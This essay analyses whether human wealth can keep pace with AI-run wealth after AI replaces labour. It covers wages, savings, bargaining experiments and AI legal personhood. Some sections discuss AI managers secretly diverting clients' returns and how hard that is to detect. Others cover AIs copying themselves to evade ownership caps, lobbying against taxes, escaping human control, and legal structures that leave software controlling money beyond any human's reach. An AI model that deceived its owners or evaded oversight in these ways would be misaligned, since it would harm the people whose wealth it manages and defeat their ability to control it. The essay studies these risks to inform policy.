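These models give little weight to the possibility that customers might value human involvement for its own sake. Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a person having been involved. When Patel asked him what would stay scarce after everything else became cheap, he suggested these, since there are only so many people. He offered this as one scenario rather than a forecast, and complained that economists lack even basic data on how demand would shift as people grew richer.

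Some people prefer work done by humans, but that preference has limits. Restrepo asks who would insist on a human therapist if a machine could do the work of a team of the world's best therapists, always available and never tired, or keep a sick child from a better doctor because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh consider a robot priest that nobody can tell from a human one. The preference seems most secure where people pay for the human effort itself and can easily verify it, as in sport. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, and people still watch humans play, though few players make a living from it.

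Patel objected that only humans prefer to be served by humans. People would buy coffee from a human barista, but they would also buy cars and medicines from the machine economy, and no money would come back, because machines wouldn't pay a human to make them coffee.

A simple account shows what follows. Let D be the income that people receive from the machine economy each year, as dividends for example, and let φ be the fraction of their spending that goes on one another's services. If they spend all they receive, their wages come to

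φD / (1 − φ).

With D at $100,000 a head and φ at 20%, average wages are $25,000. If φ rises to 50%, they are $100,000. If D is zero, people who keep buying from machines run out of money. So relational work can spread wealth from people who own shares to people who own nothing, but it does not bring wealth into the human economy. This spreading could prevent a loss of wages even while the human share of all wealth was falling. The size of D would depend on how well human savings do.

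*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about the same leak of money from humans to AIs. In its model, two powerful AIs and two humans trade using a fixed amount of money, and every buyer gets more satisfaction per dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs therefore never buy from the humans. Any dollar that a human spends on an AI never returns to the humans, so in the long run they do best by trading only with each other, and in every equilibrium the AIs bring them no benefit.

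The result depends on holding prices fixed. In the meals example, a human who can't sell a meal for ten reports can ask for nine, and the AI gains by accepting. Cai and colleagues don't allow this discount, so they assume comparative advantage away without refuting it. But whatever the prices, people need some income to keep buying from machines.

AIs that owned wealth could provide this demand if they, too, valued human company. Patel assumes they wouldn't, but nobody has evidence either way, since AIs do not yet have fortunes to spend. A small share of economic output would be enough. If the world economy doubled ten times and these AIs spent a thousandth of its output on human company, they would be paying people about as much as the whole world produces today.

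### Horses and the employment figures

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, whose role in farming first shrank and then disappeared when tractors arrived. For most of the nineteenth century, machines had increased demand for horses. Railways brought more goods to haul to and from stations, and between 1840 and 1900 the number of horses and mules in the United States rose about sixfold, to more than 21 million. The number peaked at around 26 million during the First World War and fell to about 3 million by 1960. The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed. Smith thinks feed mattered less than land for stables and the human effort of looking after the horses, all of which could by then be put to better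 use.

Human employment still looks healthy. Imas told Patel in June 2026 that the share of prime-age adults in work was higher than at any time except 2000, although machines had by then taken over nearly all the jobs Ricardo worried about. These figures can't settle what superintelligence would do, because today's AI does only part of people's work, and both sides expect workers to do well at that stage. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages are still rising shortly before they collapse, and the figures for horses would also have looked reassuring in 1900. *The economics of transformative AI*, which summarises a talk by Korinek, says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it has done so while humans were the bottleneck.

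Horses have since made a partial comeback. The United States now has more than six million, which people keep mainly for riding, racing and company, so in a sense they work in the relational sector. But their owners decide how many there will be. Unlike horses, humans own nearly everything at present, and many of them can vote. People with enough property can live without a job, and voters can support taxes on the machines that replace them. Property and votes do not keep wages up, however, and they protect people's subsistence only as far as people actually have land, savings or a vote, which a great many do not.

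## Can humans' savings keep pace with wealth run by AIs?

People who can no longer earn a living by working have to live on what they own. In the models of leakage and patience, human wealth falls behind because AIs invest better, spend less, or keep part of the return on human property. But a human owner could hire an equally good AI and tell it to copy the other AIs.

### Copying the winning strategy

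Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) is the best-known form of this reply. The name comes from game theory. In some board games an extra move can never hurt, so if the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any move and then use the same method. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applies the idea to competition with unaligned AIs. He supposes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains them about as much influence. The humans can decide later how to use that influence.

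Suppose humans control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI, and each group could copy what the AI does. By symmetry, each of the hundred parties can expect a hundredth of the future, so humans can expect to keep their 99%. Christiano took this argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. He doesn't claim that its premise is true. When the commenter Wei Dai said that "assumption" was a misleading word for something people would have to work to bring about, Christiano agreed that the research goal deserved a better name.

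The premise fails if humans can't build AIs that are both capable and loyal, because the unaligned AI could then think of things that no human's adviser would. It can also fail when loyal AIs are available. Christiano worries that people will still give their resources to some unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time", adding to the wealth they are competing against.

Wei Dai thought that making an AI safe might make it less competitive. People make mistakes about money and often can't follow a subtle plan. An AI that deferred to its user would respect those mistakes, and unaligned AIs would take advantage of them. Christiano answered that he had in mind an order closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company", with an even smarter AI on the user's side judging which resources were worth having. Dai suspected that Christiano was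 thinking of narrow orders when he argued that such an AI was safe, and of broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano doubted that this hid an important problem, and they did not settle the matter. Dai's worry seems at least partly right, because an owner who gives the broad order needs some way to tell whether they still control the money.

Some strategies are also hard for humans to copy. An AI could threaten to release a plague, and people could not usefully threaten the same in return because a plague would not hurt the AI. The law forbids such threats, so they matter less in an economy where everybody obeys it. But people may also refuse legal ways to make money, such as evicting a tenant who is ill or selling the land where their parents are buried, and an owner without those scruples would earn slightly more.

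### What it costs to stay alive

Humans also have to spend some of their wealth on present needs, such as food. Christiano suggests considering only people's long-term preferences. On this view, spending on the present gives unaligned AIs a one-time advantage but does not otherwise change the competition.

A small calculation shows when that is right. Suppose a person starts with wealth W, earns a return r, and spends a fixed sum c each year. An AI starts with the same wealth, earns the same return and spends nothing. In the long run the person's wealth, as a fraction of the AI's, settles at

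1 − c/(rW).

With a return of 20% and spending of $20,000 a year, a person who starts with $2 million ends up with 95% as much as an AI that starts with the same amount and spends nothing. For a person who starts with $200,000, the share falls to half and then stays there. A person who starts with $100,000 spends the whole return and never gets richer, and anyone who starts with less eventually runs out of money.

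If the cost of living stays constant, wealth run by AIs gains only a one-time advantage over the savings of people who are already comfortable. If those people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth rather than a fixed amount, or if AIs bid up the price of land and energy as the economy grows, the gap keeps widening. Trammell and Patel suggest that, without other redistribution, the law might need to cap how fast people can spend their capital.

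### Would equally good advisers earn equal returns?

In an essay on capital and human ambition, which Astral Codex Ten summarises, Rudolf Laine argues that equally good AI advisers would freeze the distribution of wealth. He worries about the divide between rich and poor humans, and in the best case he expects "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that wealth would freeze like this. Suppose everyone received a basic income of $50,000 and invested money grew a thousandfold in the first year. A person who invested half of their income would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next $50,000. People born later would start far behind anyone who had been investing for centuries. He also points out that families divide their fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and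 each of them has four, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. Dividing a fortune makes humans more equal but doesn't reduce their total wealth, so it gives AIs no advantage unless the heirs are worse savers.

Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget for advice to get the same quality of advice, but wealthier investors can spend more on it. If each spends 1% of their wealth, a person with $100,000 buys $1,000 worth of an AI's thinking and a fund with $100 billion buys $1 billion worth. The small saver keeps up only if extra thinking soon stops improving returns. However, small savers can easily share advice, since a million people who own the same fund need only one adviser.

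Even with identical advice, owners might take different amounts of risk. For example, an investment that either gains 50% or loses 40% each year, with equal odds, gains 5% on average. Yet a good year followed by a bad one turns $100 into $90, so anyone who keeps all their money in it will almost certainly end up with very little. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, an investor would put in a quarter of their money and hold the rest in cash, for typical growth of about 0.6% a year. An investor who is afraid of losing the rent money and puts in only a twentieth gets about 0.2%. Trammell and Patel note that if everybody saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who follow roughly this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually. A human's AI could follow the rule as well as any other AI, but a human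 who needs the money next month might sensibly tell it not to.

### How unequal are returns today?

Investors have never had equally good advisers, and their returns differ a lot. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used twelve years of Norwegian tax records covering the whole population. Yearly returns were 18 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of net worth than at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Debt explains part of that gap. Somebody who owns a house worth slightly more than the mortgage has little net worth, so interest payments and small losses are large as a percentage of it.

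Returns also differed among people who held the same kinds of asset, and the same people tended to earn high returns year after year. Fagereng and colleagues attribute this partly to risk and the size of people's holdings, and partly to financial knowledge and entrepreneurial talent. Good AI advice could plausibly close the gap in knowledge, but it would do less about differences in the size of holdings.

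University endowments show the effect of size on returns more clearly, because mortgages don't complicate the comparison as they do for households. Trammell and Patel cite data from Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* on some 850 American institutions from 1980 to 2010. After inflation and management costs, Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2% a year, while endowments below $100 million earned 6.2%. Over thirty years, that difference makes the richer fund grow three times as much as the poorer one, and over a century it would grow about forty times as much. Piketty argues that large funds earn more because they can hire better managers and buy investments that small ones can't. Harvard spent nearly $100 million a year on management, only about 0.3% of its endowment.

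The advantage did not last, though. The investment consultant Richard Ennis calculated in *Institutional Investment Strategy and Manager Choice* (2020) that American endowments trailed a comparable set of index funds by 1.6 percentage points a year in the decade to June 2018. An ordinary saver with a cheap index fund and no adviser would have done better than a typical endowment.

Index funds work well only while the best firms sell their shares to the public. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. They calculated this from data in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, on the value of shares in closely held non-financial companies and the assets of non-financial corporations. These percentages rely on estimates, because nobody trades most closely held shares. The percentage can rise because private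 firms become more valuable, even if no more firms stay private. Closely held companies also include many family businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

Trammell and Patel nevertheless have a good reason to expect the trend to continue. A modern firm's value often lies in secret technology rather than equipment. Outsiders can't easily judge what the technology is worth, and explaining it to them would help competitors. A large investor can pay to inspect it privately, but small investors can't, so they will offer less for the shares. If wealth became very concentrated, firms would also have less reason to go public, because for most firms the little money everyone else had to invest wouldn't justify the paperwork.

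AI might reverse this by making secret technology easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Governments could help by letting banks invest deposits more freely, or by taxing private firms more heavily than public ones. Public companies can also own parts of private ones, so anyone with shares in Microsoft owns a little of OpenAI.

All these figures compare humans with other humans. They show that lasting differences in returns are possible and that the size of a fortune is one cause, but nobody has yet measured the return on a fortune that an AI managed for itself.

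### When a better AI bargains with a worse one

Researchers have begun to measure something narrower, which is what happens when people's AIs bargain with one another. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each then got an AI agent with $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. (One man's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned.)

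Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

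Hardly any participants noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a perfectly fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, which is not far from chance. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect either.

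The traders were colleagues exchanging things they didn't much need, in a market that Anthropic had not designed to be especially competitive. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tests a harsher setting, though without real customers. Its buyer and seller agents haggle over the prices of real consumer products, and some models negotiate much better deals than others. Some agents also overspend or accept unreasonable deals.

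Speed can matter more than bargaining skill. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a simulated economy in which customers' agents choose among businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to take the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. All the models they tested had this bias. A business with faster machines could therefore have beaten one with better products.

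The effect of such gaps on a person's wealth over decades depends on how often the person trades. A seller with Haiku lost about 13% of the average price. Somebody who sold a tenth of their wealth each year on those terms would lose 1.3% of their wealth annually, and after fifty years would have about half as much as they would have had with a better agent. Somebody who bought listed shares at the public price and kept them would lose almost nothing this way. People with weak AIs therefore have good reason to prefer standard goods at posted prices and to trade as little as they can. But houses, private companies and legal settlements don't have posted prices, so some bargaining is unavoidable.

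### Can today's AIs run a business or a portfolio?

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude lost money in the first trial, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. By April 2026 Andon Labs, which had worked on that trial, was ready to open a boutique in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna, with $100,000 to start and a three-year lease.

In a public test in autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for a little over two weeks. Two made money and four lost heavily, with the worst losing more than 60%. Newer models would probably do better, but a contest that short mostly measures luck.

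A standard rule of thumb gives an idea of how long a fair test would take. If a manager truly differs from the market by α percentage points a year, and luck moves each year's result by about σ points either way, an observer needs roughly

(2σ/α)²

years to tell the difference from luck. A manager who beats the market by two points in an average year, with ten points of luck, needs a century to prove it. No experiment with AI shops or portfolios comes anywhere near that, so the evidence so far says very little about who would hold the wealth after several decades.

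### How would an owner know that the manager was loyal?

The same formula implies that disloyalty is hard to detect. Suppose an AI manager secretly diverts one percentage point of the return each year to its own purposes. The owner would need about 400 years to be reasonably sure of this from results alone. After fifty years, the owner would have 39% less than an honest manager would have delivered, and might still be satisfied. Participants in Anthropic's market failed to notice much larger losses, even though they could have looked at the deals.

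Copying an AI makes its performance easier to judge in one respect. A regulator or developer could give the same system 400 separate portfolios and learn as much in a year as one owner would in 400 years, as long as luck affected each portfolio independently. The test works only if the AI behaves as it would with a real client. An owner could also have a second AI check each transaction, preferably one from a different developer so that the two were less likely to share a fault or an interest in hiding it.

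Another proposal is to give AI agents a fiduciary duty, the strict legal duty that trustees owe to the people whose money they manage. Trustees must put those people's interests first, avoid conflicts of interest and keep proper accounts, and a court can make a dishonest trustee repay the money. Defenders of the proposal use it to answer the argument that humans will lose most of their territory to a cleverer species, as chimpanzees did. They say chimpanzees had no such institution, and that with one they could have hired humans as their agents and invested in the stock market.

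The problem with this reply is that the chimpanzees would have had to trust other humans to judge whether their agents were honest. Judges today can understand what a trustee did, but a court that couldn't follow an AI's decisions would need AIs of its own, and those would need to be loyal too. An AI that owns nothing also can't pay damages, so the duty would have to fall on the company that supplied it.

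Engineers working on Ethereum, a public blockchain, are developing a standard called ERC-8004 that would give AI agents an identity and a public record of ratings from earlier clients. The ratings could expose a careless agent but would offer less protection against one that behaved well until a client trusted it with a fortune.

Owners might not know what they own. Bernard Madoff's clients received statements showing steady profits, and by the time he confessed in 2008 the statements added up to about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. An analyst, Harry Markopolos, had been warning American regulators about him for years. AI could make that kind of deception easier and more thorough. Malicious software on a person's phone might show them a false account balance, invent news reports and videos to explain it, and answer in a convincing voice when they rang the bank.

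Honest records held by an independent party protect investors fairly well against false statements. Madoff could deceive his clients for so long partly because his own firm claimed to hold their shares. But insiders could also take value from small shareholders while the records stayed accurate. A company might stop paying dividends and hire its largest investors at enormous salaries, or a group of insiders might buy it for less than it was worth. The law already restricts such dealings, and large funds that sue over them also protect small investors, but only while the funds can work out what the company's AIs have done.

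### The rush to save before AI arrives

People who expect to depend on capital later might try to build up as much as possible while they still have wages. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models what happens if everybody does. AI arrives on an uncertain date and takes over all human work. The wages that workers used to earn then go to whoever controls the AIs, and a household's share of them is proportional to

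k^λ,

where k is its wealth on that date. If λ is 0, every household gets the same. If λ is 1, a household twice as rich gets twice as much, and if λ is 2 it gets four times as much.

A household that saves more can therefore take a larger share from its neighbours, but they can all do the same. In the model, every household starts with the same wealth and makes the same choices, so they all give up consumption and none of them gains a larger share. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma. With λ at 1, one-year interest rates start at 10% or 16%, depending on which of two forecasts of AI's arrival people believe, compared with about 3% if wealth did not affect who controlled the AIs. Households save around 80% of all output, which Maresca admits is extreme, and he says real people would react less strongly.

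The race is futile partly because, under the model's assumptions, the total amount of labour is fixed when AI arrives, so households can only compete over how to divide it. If extra saving paid for more data centres and robots, society would end up with more machines. And if some AIs owned wealth, humans who all saved more would own a larger share of total wealth, even if none of them gained on the others.

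Many people could not invest anyway, because they spend their wages on rent and food. Those who can save get conflicting advice. Alexander thinks index funds are the sensible choice for most people, since the economy might grow so much that it would be silly to risk missing out by trying to pick winners. Trammell and Patel write for readers who care more about their share of all wealth than about how much they can spend. They advise anyone who isn't already among the richest to start early, invest in private AI firms and take unusually large risks, and they warn that most who do so will go bust. A person with modest savings may therefore have to choose between a small chance of keeping up with the largest fortunes and a much better chance of being able to pay for food.

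## Will AIs be owners at all?

If every AI remains someone's property and works for its owner, the fortunes that outgrow small savers' wealth will all belong to other people. Humans as a group can lose their share of wealth to AIs only if AIs can keep what they gain, which depends on whether software can own things, in law or in practice.

### What the law allows now

A legal person doesn't need a mind or a body. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the dominant theory defines a legal person as anything that has legal rights or duties, so companies, cities and even ships can qualify. A legislature could therefore give software the right to own property without first deciding whether it is conscious.

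According to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, AI systems for now count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, courts look for a person to hold responsible, as they do when a dog bites someone. Objects can't own anything, so whatever an AI earns belongs to a person or company. Still, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that no human has looked at, and it binds the people or firms that use them.

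In 2022 Idaho became the first state to rule out personhood for AI. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2026) says that AI "shall not be granted personhood" and lets existing companies keep theirs. Utah followed in 2024 with a more carefully worded law. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and rule-making agencies to grant AI, or recognise it as having, the rights of an individual or of any other legal person, so it also rules out the narrower status that a company has. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the Utah law in court, and its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional. North Dakota legislators considered a ban that would have covered corporations too, but replaced it with a general definition of "person".

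Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would go much further. As introduced, it would stop AIs from owning or controlling property, including bank accounts and digital assets, from serving as company directors or managers, and from marrying. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) points out that the marriage clause, which attracted most of the attention, also affects property, because marriage can bring joint ownership and inheritance without a will.

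Idaho and Utah forbid legal personhood for AI, but neither ban stops software from running a company, because the company is the legal person. The legal scholar Linda Halsey argued in 2024 that Idaho's ban fits badly with companies that operate through AI and that the state should repeal it. Ohio's bill is meant to close this gap by covering control of property as well as ownership. Read literally, though, it might also cover the trading programs that banks already use.

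### How an AI could control property without owning it

The law professor Shawn Bayern described the best-known route in a 2015 article. Someone founds a limited liability company, a kind of American company whose members write most of its rules. The founder makes it a rule that the company must follow the output of a certain program, puts in some money, and then resigns, leaving the company with no members. The company still owns its money and can make contracts and sue, but nobody has the right to overrule the program.

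Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a fixed period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks that in some states the founder could opt out of this rule. The founder could also set up two companies that own each other, so that neither runs out of members. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that this is a misreading of the statutes, which assume that a company has members. Nobody seems to have tested the argument in court, and American judges have so far looked for humans behind the software. Ooki DAO, for example, ran a trading platform through software and its members' votes. A federal court treated it as an association of those members and in 2023 ordered it to pay about $640,000.

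A trust is a more traditional way to separate control from ownership. The trustee, who must be a person or a company, legally owns the assets. Some American states and offshore islands allow trusts that serve a purpose instead of particular people, and that purpose might be keeping a certain AI running. The founder could also tell the trustee to follow the AI's investment decisions. The trustee would still answer to a court, so this arrangement gives an AI less independence than Bayern's.

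Holding cryptocurrency doesn't require being a legal person. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it, and a program can have the key. The most famous case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. The bot then promoted a joke currency whose total market value passed $1 billion that autumn. Admirers had sent the bot enough of this currency to make it a millionaire on paper, though Ayrey kept control of the wallet.

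Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, shows that software can go on handling money after every human has lost the power to stop it. Its developers gave up the power to change its main parts in 2020. The American government imposed sanctions on it in 2022, after more than $7 billion had passed through it, but an appeals court ruled in 2024 that those parts were not property because nobody could own them. Tornado Cash is not an AI, however, and the money belonged to its users.

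Requiring a human director wouldn't necessarily put a human in control. In 1998 a British government review estimated that the roughly 575 inhabitants of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships. Three of them held at least 1,600 each. They can't have done much more than sign papers, and people could do the same for companies run by AIs.

A useful test of whether an AI owns money in practice is whether any human can take it back. Ayrey could, and so could the firms that gave AIs shops to run and portfolios to trade, so no AI in the well-documented cases had become an owner even in practice. Those experiments involved at most about a hundred thousand dollars each, and all the well-documented cases of AIs controlling money are tiny by the standards of the world economy.

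### Argentina's plan for companies without people

Argentina may become the first country to change the law. In June 2026 President Javier Milei proposed a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that such a corporation could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any, and that the bill would replace company legislation in force since 1972. A Senate committee took up the stalled bill again in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Analysts quoted in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* (Culshaw, 2026) called it a leap into the void at the end of September, when it was still a bill.

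The bill is more cautious than Milei's announcement. An "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee it, and the company would be liable for damage its AI causes, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. Diego Duprat, one of the bill's authors, compares such companies to shops without cashiers.

However, administrators have duties but do not own the company, so they have no claim on its profits. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes a company that could hold assets with no shareholders. If that version becomes law, a company could operate without any human ever being entitled to its earnings. It could spend everything on chips and electricity for itself, and the administrator might have no reason to object as long as the company paid its debts.

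### The dilemma over granting property

thezvi describes the choice as a dilemma. He thinks that AIs with property rights will end up with all the capital, even if everyone respects human property. But if AIs have no property rights, they will find it very difficult to operate and transact, and the system of property itself may stop working.

People who would deny AIs property can answer that AIs can trade without owning anything. A company's buyer orders steel with the company's money, and an AI can do the same. The Roman economy relied on trade of this kind. Slaves could not own anything, but many ran shops and workshops with a fund called a *peculium*, which legally belonged to their master. If the master stayed out of the business, creditors could generally claim no more than the fund was worth. But masters also let slaves use the fund to buy their freedom, partly because slaves worked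 harder when they had something to gain. Owners of AIs might similarly let them keep some of the proceeds if that made them work better, though nothing suggests that it would with today's AIs.

Assadi, like Salib and Goldstein, wants to give AIs a stake in the law, because an AI that owns nothing has no savings to lose by breaking it. An aligned AI wouldn't need that incentive. Savings would give a misaligned AI a reason to obey the law, but it could also use them to lobby politicians and pay for more copies of itself.

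People who would grant AIs property rights can answer that governments could tax AIs to stop them from accumulating everything. In the earlier example, AI-owned wealth grows at 25% a year and human wealth at 20%. A yearly tax of 5% on AI-owned wealth would close the gap, and humans would keep their 99% share. Limiting how much each AI may own would work less well. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026) argues that AI personhood differs from anything the law has recognised before because one system can become thousands or millions overnight. An AI limited to $1 million could make a thousand copies that together hold $1 billion. A flat tax would raise the same amount however many copies there were, provided that AIs didn't persuade the government to abolish it.

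Milei argues for recognition on other grounds in the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He replies to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that companies with no humans behind them will lobby politicians and sue people. Milei would rather be cheated by an AI that has assets he can claim than by one that has none. He thinks that the riskier such companies are, the more important it is to know what they own. He adds that a court can dissolve a company that misbehaves.

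This is a good argument against leaving AI-controlled wealth where nobody can tax or claim it. It is a weaker argument that victims would be protected, because a company's assets may be far too small to compensate them. Suppose a venture has a 90% chance of making $1 million and a 10% chance of doing $20 million of damage. On average it does $1.1 million more harm than good. If a firm puts the venture in a separate AI company with assets of $100,000, the firm can expect to make about $890,000, since $100,000 is the most it can lose. Brakel warns of this use of AI personhood. Governments could require such companies to carry insurance, but they could require the same of the humans who own AIs today.

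Milei also thinks that the economy would stop for lack of demand in a world of haves and have-nots. That might be true if only humans could buy things, but a company without shareholders can buy machines and electricity for itself. Granting AIs property would therefore make the economy less dependent on human customers, which would weaken the protection he relies on.

It seems better to wait before giving AIs property rights while they can trade on behalf of human owners, since those rights would be hard to take back. The case for waiting weakens if AIs come to control large sums anyway, because denying them legal ownership would then hide them from the tax office without stopping them from being owners in practice.

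### Would a ban hold?

Beren would go beyond denying AIs legal title. He wants to prevent populations of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. Agents that automate a business process or organise an event would remain legal, but only humans would be allowed to pursue long-term goals. Regulators could require a human in the loop, or at least systems that humans can audit and control. He thinks this is feasible because independent AIs offer little profit and regulation has held back nuclear power and genetic engineering for much weaker reasons.

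Nuclear power is a discouraging example, though. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China was building more than any other country. A ban on independent AIs would face the same problem as high taxes on capital, since one country could gain by opting out. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor who studies AI, told CNA that Argentina could gain a "huge competitive advantage" by welcoming AI businesses. But the president's office said the bill had not yet led any company to commit to investing, and an investor in AI start-ups said founders care most about chips, energy and computing power.

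Even if profit is a weak motive for letting AIs own property, people might have others. Alexander and colleagues ask what will happen when people want to leave money to a companion robot or set it free. Brakel reports that more than a hundred people attended a funeral for a discontinued Anthropic model. But Brakel also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters wanted AI always to remain a tool and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights.

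A small country could ignore foreign opinion and sell registrations to companies controlled by software. The law professor Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that competition between governments for company registrations would make such companies hard to prevent. In shipping, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands already register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. The Marshall Islands also gives legal standing to organisations run through software, as an anonymous article on the website Mentat notes. Other countries protect themselves by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports, and they could check foreign companies in a similar way. A company registered abroad still needs chips, electricity and usually a bank, and the countries that have these could refuse to deal with any company that can't name a human owner. The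 United States began collecting the names of companies' real owners in 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted all domestic companies.

Beren expects some AIs to escape human control eventually, regardless of the law. He hopes that people and loyal AIs could stop them from gaining much power until humans can merge with machines. Even an imperfect ban on AI ownership would be worth having, because humans' share of wealth falls far more slowly when they lose only a little of the return on their wealth.

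An early sign that AIs were becoming owners would be a company with no human shareholders opening a bank account or buying land. A stronger sign would be an AI that paid for its own computing power out of its earnings for years, with nobody entitled to the surplus. Governments that keep registers of owners could also track the share of company assets with no identifiable human owner. The clearest evidence would be a person with an undisputed legal right to an AI's money who tried to take it back and could not.
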